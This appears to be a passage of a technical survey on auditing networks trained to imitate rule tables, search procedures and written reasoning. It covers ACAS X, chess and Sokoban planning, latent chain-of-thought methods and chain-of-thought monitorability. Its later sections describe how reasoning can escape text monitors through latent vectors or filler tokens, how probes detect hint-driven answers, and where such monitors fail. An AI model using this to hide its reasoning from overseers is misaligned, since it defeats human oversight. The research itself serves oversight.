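Even the larger system would fit on current aircraft computers, which have hundreds of megabytes of memory. But these sizes do not show how large a Safety Net for the real ACAS X family would be. For example, the turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in the full version would have to cover about 1.2 billion situations, instead of 53,792.

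The small table also restores some of what auditors lose when a network imitates a rule table. It lists every grid point where the network is wrong, so auditors can look for patterns in its mistakes. Engineers can also make small, predictable edits again without retraining the network, because adding an entry changes the advice only for readings that round to that point.

Real readings usually fall between grid points. The Safety Net rounds them to the nearest point and gives the advice the table lists there. In the turning system, directions on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so the advice may be for an intruder up to 4.5 degrees away from the real one. The original designs instead blend the scores of the surrounding entries, which can lead to a different advisory. The guarantee of exact agreement therefore covers the listed entries, but not everything the original system would do in flight.

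An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, came with a guarantee that covered inputs between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, its developers divided the possible inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network's advice throughout each box. Where the check failed or was inconclusive, they stored the table's advice. They did this only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

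Neither design makes the table's advice safe. If following that advice would lead an aircraft into a collision, so would following a Safety Net that reproduces the table exactly. Auditors would still have to analyse whole flights, for example with Bak and Tran's backward search, which suits systems that round their inputs.

### Requirements in metres

Safety requirements are about distances, speeds and roads, but a verifier checks statements about the numbers that enter and leave a network. These numbers often differ from the physical measurements because engineers usually rescale readings before giving them to a network. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the network with proofs about the system around it.

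Their example is a simulated car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a network corrects its course using the current and previous readings from a position sensor. The researchers wanted to prove that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind changes gradually and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

They first used Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to establish that the car stays on the road if its controller obeys a certain rule. Let *p* be the current reading, *q* the previous one and *v* the change in sideways speed that the controller orders. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller must satisfy:

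```
−1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25
```

The network never receives *p* and *q* in metres. The software rescales positions between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If *x* and *y* are the rescaled readings, the rule becomes:

```
2.75 < v + 16x − 8y < 5.25
```

The verifier then proves this second statement about the actual network. A road-safety specialist would hardly recognise the statement, and a mistake in the conversion would be easy to miss. For example, engineers might rescale positions using a range of −5 to 5 metres in the car but −4 to 4 metres in the proof, so the verifier would prove a true statement about the wrong positions.

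In the Vehicle language, people write the requirement once, in metres, together with the rescaling formula. Its compiler then generates the statement for the verifier, Agda code for the rest of the proof, and a loss function for training the network to meet the requirement. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network's file, so that Agda rejects the proof if someone retrains the network without verifying it again.

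Daggitt and colleagues proved that the versions for training and verification express the same requirement, but they have not proved this for the Agda version. Agda also accepts the verifier's answer without checking it, because Vehicle does not yet supply a proof that Agda can check. Like many verifiers, Vehicle assumes exact arithmetic. It can verify only linear requirements, which rules out any that multiply two of the network's inputs.

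Above all, someone must be able to state the requirement exactly. This is possible for a car that must stay on a road, but Daggitt and colleagues say Vehicle is hard to apply to language and images, where correctness has no clear definition.

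## What happens when search and planning are trained into a network?

Unlike the collision-avoidance table, which listed every answer in advance, a search procedure works out each answer on demand. Search can be compiled into a policy network, which then chooses moves without searching. Much of the research on this uses chess, where programs search well and puzzles have known solutions.

### The record that a search leaves

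AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines a neural network with an explicit method called Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations from the current position.

*AlphaViT* (2024), a paper about a program that plays several board games, lists what AlphaZero stores for each move in the tree: the number of visits, the total and average of the values found after that move, and the probability the policy gives it. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update the numbers stored for every move along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most.

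Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest score:

```
score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)
```

*Q* is the move's average value, *P* is the probability the policy gives it, *N* is its number of visits, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Suppose a player has three legal moves, *c* is 2, and the search has run 100 simulations.

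| Move | P | N | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Capture | 0.30 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Sacrifice | 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The policy gave the sacrifice little chance, but the positions beyond it have turned out well, so the next simulation goes there.

An auditor can see in the finished tree the moves the program examined, the value of each, and the line of play that decided the choice. If the sacrifice gives up a knight to force checkmate, the auditor can follow the most visited moves and find the checkmate. To learn why the program rejected the capture, the auditor can look up the opponent's best reply to it. The auditor can then forbid that reply and run the search again to see whether the decision changes.

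The search record has gaps because most of its values come from the network, which gives no reasons for them. Leela's search uses the rules of chess to score checkmates and draws exactly, but for any other new position the auditor sees only the network's estimate.

### Training a policy on visit counts

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games, which included 44 million games of chess. Suppose the search in the example ends with 112 visits to the quiet move, 48 to the capture and 640 to the sacrifice. Dividing each count by 800 gives a training target of 0.14, 0.06 and 0.80.

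The training software then adjusts the network's weights to bring its policy closer to that target. If the policy gives the three moves probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the loss is:

```
loss = −(0.14 ln p₁ + 0.06 ln p₂ + 0.80 ln p₃)
```

The loss is 1.99 with the original probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and it reaches its minimum of 0.62 when the probabilities equal the target. Training therefore makes the network more likely to suggest the sacrifice without a search. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the target for the probabilities is available as soon as the search finishes, while the target for the value output isn't available until the game ends.

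The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that search improves on the policy because it concentrates visits on the moves with the highest values. Each search depends on the latest network, so the source program changes during training.

According to the same paper, AlphaZero's training example for each search contains only the position, the final proportions and the result of the game. It omits the opponent's replies, the values of individual moves and the line that led to checkmate. An auditor who sees only the 0.06 for the capture cannot tell whether the search examined that move and found a strong reply, or hardly examined it because the old policy had given it a low probability.

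Developers could save the search trees, or save the old networks and repeat the searches. Either would show how the training target was produced, but not how the new network reaches its answer.

AlphaZero still searches when it competes, so it produces a search tree for each move. The tree is absent only when engineers use the policy network alone.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to play chess without explicit search. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the value of every legal move in 530 million positions from online games. This produced 15 billion values and would have taken one processor 8,864 days, or about a twentieth of a second per value. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the values. The best of them reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in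 fast games against people on the website Lichess.

Such a network gives an auditor a value for every legal move, which is more than a policy's probabilities offer, but not the line of play behind the value. Stockfish's evaluations are not fully explicit either. Sandmann and colleagues note that since 2020 the engine has relied mainly on a small neural network to evaluate positions, though it still searches.

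### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A policy network doesn't build a search tree, but it might still calculate future moves internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such calculations in one of Leela's policy networks. Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of searches by an earlier one. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a text, so the researchers could examine its internal values square by square.

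They selected about 22,500 puzzles that have a single winning line and that this network solves but a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original board. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, the correct first move became much less likely. On average, this would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the values for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would on average lower it only to about 37%.

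They also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, would lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. It predicted the best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. To check whether the probe was computing the answer itself, they trained another on a copy of the network with random weights. That probe's accuracy was only 15%, which suggests that the information comes from the trained network.

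These results show that future moves influence the network's choice in difficult puzzles, but not how the whole calculation works. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far ahead a chess network looks and whether it considers more than one line of play. Probes found some information about the seventh move in a line, counting both players' moves, but with low accuracy. In puzzles with two good options, interfering with the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so more than one line affects the choice. The parts of the network involved differed between types of puzzle, and one attention head mattered mainly when checkmate was near. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or has learned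 a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) comes closer to tracing a complete decision. It approximates each layer of a newer Leela network with thousands of separate features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a chess player would recognise, such as a square holding one of the player's own pawns.

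In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave another move, a pawn capture. The researchers found features that represent the white bishop's control of h7 and the squares that a black rook defends. When they copied the rook feature to h7, as if the rook protected that square, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

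They found that a white pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, lowered the probability the network gave the winning move. Switching off the feature for that pawn raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%. They concluded that the network was giving defence too much weight.

This is useful evidence about a fault that would have been hard to get by testing moves alone. But the trace runs through an approximation of the network, and its labels are often rough. One feature was labelled as a threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen. That threat was present in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases where the threat was present. Lin and colleagues could not interpret some features at all. By comparison, a search that looked one move ahead would have found the checkmate and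 recorded it.

### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

In the computer game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without a search algorithm to imitate or a built-in model of the game. Any planning inside these networks was learned, so an auditor has no source program to compare it with.

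In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square of the maze. When drawn as arrows, these predictions often form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they become more accurate when the network gets extra time before acting.

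The researchers then changed the plans by altering the network's internal values to favour the longer of two routes in levels they had designed. The network followed the longer walking route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, and pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 4% to 34%. An auditor who relied on these plans would often predict the network's actions correctly, though less reliably for boxes.

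Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans without probes. They studied a network of the same design, which has 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the maze. They inspected all 96 and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. For example, a high number for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

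They could also explain much of how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, and others let it turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

With this understanding, the researchers could edit the network predictably. It had trained on 10 by 10 mazes, and multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 one. They also found why it tends to choose short routes. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects a box to its target first. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Training had penalised every step, but the numbers in the plan channels do not record a route's length, so an auditor who cited the penalty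 to explain the network's choices would have given the wrong mechanism.

This network is easier to read, trace and edit than any other in this section. It is also small, its internal grids match the layout of the maze, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a meaning for 21 of its channels.

### Winning moves that the network does not play

Sandmann and colleagues studied the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues, but looked at puzzles it gets wrong. They passed the internal values from each layer through the policy output to see which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move above it.

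Filters like those in the earlier study left 8,648 such positions, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The network also had to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found was still working in these positions. Probes could identify the player's move after the opponent's reply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. As before, interfering with the squares and attention links involved made the correct move less likely.

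In 97.0% of the positions, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the rejected move than after the move the network chose. Getting these values requires making each move on the board and running the network again, so the network's choice doesn't quite contradict them. On average, the value output gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning from the puzzle position and a 75.6% chance after the correct move. A tree search obtains the second figure because it makes that move in simulation, but a policy network working alone does not.

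In 87.3% of the positions, the rejected solution involves giving up material, and in 68.3% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour safety over attack. To test whether this causes the mistakes, they altered the internal values near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the positions, none of which they had used to choose the alteration.

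This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety causes many of the errors, but the alteration also causes new ones. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The researchers have not worked out how the weights implement the preference. They tested the alteration on only one network, though other Leela networks also drop correct solutions in their later layers.

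Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search, which the network had learned to imitate, on the same positions. Its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them, so the search did not cause the network's failure. The training games probably contained no such positions, and a preference for safe moves usually works in those games. The network could therefore imitate the search well on average and still fail on these positions.

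Restoring the explicit search corrects most of the mistakes. With a limit of one evaluation, the engine solves none of these positions because it plays the network's first choice. It solves 53.7% with a limit of 8 evaluations and 99.1% with a limit of 2,048.

### Why finding the algorithm is not enough

AlphaZero follows a fixed rule of playing the move its search visited most, so an auditor who has the search tree can tell which move it will play. Leela's policy network also looks ahead, but no fixed rule links that look-ahead to its output. Later layers combine the look-ahead with other learned preferences, and the weight each receives can change from one position to the next.

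An auditor might therefore find the look-ahead, confirm that it influences the output, correctly read a winning plan, and still be wrong about the network's next move. To rely on the plan, the auditor would also have to show that the plan determines the output on the kinds of input that matter. The experiments on solved puzzles could not have revealed this problem because Jenner and colleagues deliberately excluded puzzles the network fails.

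A wrong answer is equally weak evidence that a network lacks an ability. A test of dangerous capabilities that relied only on a model's final answers could miss something the model computes internally and would reveal after a small change to its internal values. Sandmann and colleagues cite work on language models in which later layers override a correct answer, for instance with one that agrees with the user.

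### What a probe needs before anyone can use it

Probes learn from examples with known answers, which for the chess probes were the winning lines that came with the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solves, because to show that it was following some other line, they would have had to know that line. For the overridden puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues had to give their probe the correct first move, since the network's own choice pointed to the wrong square.

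To train the Sokoban probes, Bush and colleagues labelled each square with what the network went on to do there, which they could know only after it had finished the level. A trained probe can read a plan before the network acts, but an auditor has to wait until the level is finished to check that reading.

Researchers must also decide beforehand what to look for, and a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had relied partly on channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. When they used such probes to try to change where the player would walk, they succeeded in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% when they altered the plan channels directly.

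The methods of Lin and colleagues and of Taufeeque and colleagues do not require a known correct line, but people have to work out what each feature or channel means. Other researchers extract a decision tree from the policy or have a model write out its reasoning in words, which avoids using the internal values. A tree search records the line behind its choice even when that line is a blunder, which is when an investigator is most likely to ask for it.

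## What happens when written reasoning steps become internal states?

Language models often leave a record that resembles a search record, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, give a school problem as an example. Walt walked 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and the total for Monday to Wednesday was 41 miles. How far did Walt walk on Wednesday? A model trained to write out its arithmetic would ideally produce this:

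```
4 × 6 = 24
4 + 24 = 28
41 − 28 = 13
The answer is 13
```

When a model writes out its reasoning steps, an auditor can check each one and find the first mistake if the answer is wrong. The auditor can also test a step by changing 24 to 25 in the text and letting the model continue. If the model then answers 12, its later steps depended on the number written there.

The written reasoning is only partly a symbolic record. In a program, 4 × 6 is an instruction that the computer carries out, whereas a language model writes "24" because its weights made that token likely, and the text does not show how. The model can write 41 − 28 = 13 and then give a different answer, since no rule forces the answer to follow from the steps. As in Percepta's interpreter, later positions can also use internal values computed at earlier positions, even if those values never appear in the text.

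### Training the steps out of the text

Writing out reasoning steps is slow because the model has to run once for every token. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) proposed to "compile" written reasoning into a model's internal states. This is a form of imitation in which a model's written reasoning serves as the source program.

Their method has three stages. They start with a teacher model that writes out its steps, and train a student to answer using some of the teacher's internal vectors instead of the text. Next, they train a third network, the emulator, to predict those vectors from the question alone. Last, they join the emulator to the student and train the pair on final answers. The finished system answers without writing out any steps.

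They applied this method to GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. It got 2% of five-digit multiplications right without any steps and 96% right with internal steps. The version that wrote its steps out got them all right but took about five times as long as the one with internal steps. On school maths problems, the scores were 17% without steps, 22% with internal steps and 44% with written ones.

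The last stage of training made the internal steps unreadable. Before that stage, the researchers could convert the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but the system solved only 9.4% of the maths validation problems. Afterwards it solved 21.9%, but the words no longer made sense. When the researchers kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, the system solved only 13.0%, so most of the improvement depended on letting the internal steps move away from the teacher's. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices human interpretability for speed.

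CODI uses a single model as both teacher and student. As teacher, it writes out the steps. As student, it produces six vectors, each of which becomes the input for the next position, where a written chain would have a token. The training loss has three parts:

```
loss = α × (error when the model writes the steps and answer)
     + β × (error when it answers after six vectors)
     + γ × (difference between its internal values in the two cases)
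```

The third part compares internal values only at the colon in "The answer is:". It trains the six vectors to have the same effect there as the written steps, but does not specify what each vector should contain. A version built on GPT-2 solved 43.7% of the maths problems, compared with 44.1% for written steps, and took just over a third of the time. The gap was wider with a newer model of about a billion weights, which solved 55.6% with the vectors and 61.6% with written steps.

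To read the vectors, Shen and colleagues looked for the tokens in the model's vocabulary that best match each one, a technique called the logit lens. For Walt's problem, the best matches were:

| Position | Best-matching token |
|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 24 |
| Vector 1 | ! |
| Vector 2 | 28 |
| Vector 3 | !" |
| Vector 4 | 28 |
| Vector 5 | >> |
| Vector 6 | 28 |

The model then answered 13, which is correct. The table shows both intermediate results but not the multiplication or addition. A reader who already knows how to solve the problem can guess that 24 is 4 × 6. Shen and colleagues suggest that the vectors matching punctuation may be placeholders while the model completes a calculation. The table does not show why 28 appears three times.

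When this kind of reading was tested on many problems, the expected intermediate results were among the five best matches 97.1% of the time for one-step problems, 83.9% for two-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. Like the first tests of look-ahead in chess, these figures cover only problems that the model solved.

The decoded tokens also seem to leave out some of the information in the vectors. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the decoded results as its chain of thought, it solved 34.0% of the problems. Adding the operators raised this to 35.7%, compared with 43.7% when the model used the vectors themselves.

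In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to give each vector a definite meaning. They had noticed that an earlier method, Coconut, could break down when they used more vectors. With five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with almost no operators.

SIM-CoT's solution was to add a decoder during training that has to write out each step from the corresponding vector alone. For Walt's problem, it would have to produce "4 × 6 = 24" from the first vector. This raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. The finished model does not need the decoder to answer questions, but an auditor could keep it to translate the vectors into text. This resembles Tracr, but Tracr's compiler assigns each variable its place by calculation, while SIM-CoT's decoder learns from examples which vectors match which steps and might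 mistranslate vectors from other inputs.

Latent reasoning continues to improve. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) reports accuracy approaching that of written reasoning on mathematical problems, so developers who keep the written steps may soon give up speed for little gain in accuracy.

### Detecting when a hint decides the answer

An auditor may be able to detect a particular problem in a model's reasoning without reading it. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it is allowed to see. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitorability across four versions of a model with a billion weights. One answered directly, one wrote out its steps, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT.

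The task was to detect when the model relied on a hint. The researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests the correct answer. Wrong hints would have made detection too easy, because the model would seldom give that particular wrong answer on its own. The researchers counted an answer as hint-driven only if it matched the hint and the model answered differently without the hint.

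At first, some versions made little use of hints. CODI's accuracy in maths fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the question included the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four to rely on hints and saved copies at different stages, so that they could compare models that relied on hints at similar rates. By the end, every version was right more than 93% of the time with a hint, and its accuracy without one had barely changed.

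The monitors were given only the run with the hint. Some were language models that read either the model's written text or a decoded version of its vectors. Others were probes trained on the model's internal values, recorded as it answered. Each monitor's score is how often it ranked a hint-driven answer as more suspicious than one that was not hint-driven, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

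In maths, the written steps were useful because they often contradicted hint-driven answers. One model calculated 20 − 4 = 16 and 16 ÷ 20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60, as the hint suggested. The answer differed from the last calculated result in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of other cases.

The second task used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where contradictions were less common. In one contradiction, the model wrote that comforters are usually found in bedrooms, then chose "living room". The written reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of the others. Several lines of reasoning can support an answer to such a question, so the model could often write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. Monitors gained no advantage from the written reasoning on this task. To confirm this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning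 in hint-driven cases with reasoning from a random question, and a text monitor's average score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Probes were the best monitors for most tasks and versions of the model. In maths, a language model trained on text from the logit lens did about as well with the latent versions as with written steps. SIM-CoT's decoder did not help, even though it was trained to translate the vectors. Its output was noisy and repetitive in maths, and it produced the same kind of sentence each time for the everyday questions. When asked where the US keeps its gold reserve, the model correctly answered Fort Knox, but the decoder wrote six sentences about people taking a vacation in a house.

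Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the type of task and access to the model's internal values mattered more than whether the model wrote down its reasoning. This is encouraging for auditors of latent reasoning, but a successful probe does not recover the reasoning. The probes relied mainly on internal values at the answer, and they worked even on the version of the model that did no intermediate reasoning.

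Monitors for latent reasoning also transferred less well. The researchers trained the monitors on one set of questions for each task, then tested them on another set. The probes' average scores on the new questions, with the change from the familiar ones in brackets, were:

| Version of the model | New maths questions | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
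| Written steps | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On familiar everyday questions, the probe for CODI did better than the probe for written steps. An auditor who tested the CODI probe only on those questions would have overestimated it. On new questions, the probe for SIM-CoT was barely better than guessing.

The study covers one small model, one kind of hint and a habit that the researchers trained into it. The probes also needed more than 1,000 questions from each task, run with and without the hint, to learn to detect reliance on it. Like the probes for chess and Sokoban, they detect only what researchers have chosen to look for. People reading a written chain of reasoning might notice something they weren't looking for, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, call a key part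 of its appeal.

### How much reasoning reaches the text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several universities. They accept that a chain of thought may misrepresent how a model solves an easy problem, but argue that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve a hard one, which would let a monitor see the reasoning that matters most.

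Developers might rely on this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), such an argument requires either that advanced models keep writing reasoning that monitors can use or that developers train another model to translate the advanced models' internal reasoning into text. Developers would also have to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. The failure of SIM-CoT's decoder on everyday questions suggests that the translation would need thorough testing.

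The argument depends on which problems models can solve without writing out their reasoning, and models can now solve harder problems this way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 language models to answer arithmetic questions immediately, with no visible steps. Gemini 3 Flash got 96.0% of four-digit multiplications right. In 2023, Deng and colleagues needed special training to get a similar result from GPT-2.

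The researchers then inserted meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it gave no information about any of them. Even so, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on questions with several nested operations. A person reading the output would see only the filler and the answer, with no sign of the work that produced the improvement.

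Some models did not benefit, and the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning. The filler may also help in more than one way. In one experiment with another model, accuracy improved even when the researchers prevented the model from using the question at the filler positions, so it could not have been working on the question there.

These results mean that an auditor cannot treat a chain of thought as a complete record, or assume that a short one means the model had little to work out. They do not refute Korbak and colleagues, whose argument is based on problems too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues say that recent progress in reasoning without text already casts doubt on the future of chain-of-thought monitoring.

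### Four properties of a trace

Distilling written steps into vectors damages some properties useful to an auditor more than others. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues distinguished four properties that people tend to treat as one. Applying their definitions to CODI and SIM-CoT shows more exactly what is lost.

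| Property | Question | After the steps become vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can an observer see the reasoning? | Lost, unless someone decodes the vectors |
| Faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the answer? | Auditors have to test this for the decoded text |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism and change the behaviour by altering it? | Depends on the behaviour, as it did before |
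| Monitorability | Can a given monitor detect a given behaviour better than a simple baseline? | Partly survives for reliance on hints, if the monitor can use internal values |

Li and colleagues use two experiments to show why evidence for one property does not establish another. In the first, language models analysed code for security flaws. Removing an internal direction linked to identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written analysis reflects something that influences the answer.

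Yet a jury of three other language models could not reliably judge the analyses, even with the code, the full reasoning and a reference answer. The jury graded one model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For example, it accepted a claim that a hidden end-of-text character would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The program had no such flaw, because the copying functions stop at that same character. Two people with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the problem was with the jury.

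In the second experiment, a false claim that an expert favoured a wrong option often changed a model's answer. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. Seven attempts to find the part of the model responsible for the change failed. Most written traces mentioned the expert, but this does not prove that they described the expert's influence accurately.

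The same caution applies to Ferreira and colleagues' results. Their probes are evidence that one behaviour can be monitored, but they do not show that a decoded trace is faithful, or that anyone has found the mechanism by which the hint changes the answer.

Auditors also differ in what they can see. Li and colleagues distinguish between a model's internal values, its raw reasoning text, a processed summary of that text and an explanation written for users. Latent reasoning removes the raw text. An outside auditor without access to the internal values would have only the answer and any account the developer chose to generate. In maths, that might still be enough to detect some reliance on hints. A text monitor for CODI given only the question and the answer scored 0.81 on new problems, compared with 0.87 for the probe.

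Reading suffers the most of the six audit tasks. Tracing remains possible in a narrow sense, since a computer can record all six vectors exactly, but the record no longer consists of steps that a person can check. To test a step, an auditor has to work out which change to a vector would have the same effect as replacing 24 with 25 in written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues mention research in which swapping internal values showed that CODI's vectors can store intermediate results, so such tests may be feasible. Any justification based on decoded text needs evidence that the text is accurate. Auditors lose little ability to prove properties, because even a written chain that contains a valid proof about one problem doesn't prove how the model will behave on the next.

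### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less useful even when it stays in text. Developers often reward models for shorter chains of thought to save money, and the models may then omit steps that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues tested whether further training could restore those steps.

They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to solve science problems with less text. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and took the square root to get a monitorability score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. This score measures how clear and complete the text is, unlike Ferreira and colleagues'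 scores, which measure how well monitors detect a specific behaviour.

The further training rewards reasoning that helps to predict the output that follows it. For each question, the model produces several chains of thought, each with an output. The software then calculates how likely each output would be after every one of those chains:

```
reward = [ln(probability after its own chain)
          − ln(average probability after all the chains)] ÷ output length
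```

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote would not help predict the output. Training concentrates on the least informative chains.

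A model could earn this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage that, the researchers also penalise the model if the outputs that tend to follow a given chain change. They do not tell the model which behaviour a monitor will look for.

On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the monitorability lost through shortening while preserving 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It also worked on question sets outside its training data, though less well on competition mathematics, where it recovered 23.6% of the loss and kept 72.5% of the reduction. Two other AI judges also found an improvement on the science questions. But a simple reward for writing more was competitive in this experiment, so the extra length may account for much of the gain.

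For models that reason in vectors, a similar reward might make the vectors more informative about the answer, but people would still have to decode them. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that future research could combine written and latent reasoning, or reserve some vectors and train them specifically to support monitoring.

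## Does a causal model stay checkable after it is trained into a network?

With a causal model, auditors can precisely test whether a network uses a vector that decodes to "4 × 6 = 24" as the value 24.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that calculates its value from the variables that influence it. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The aircraft rule is a small causal model in which the distance determines `near`, the closing speed determines `closing`, and `near` and `closing` together determine `warn`.

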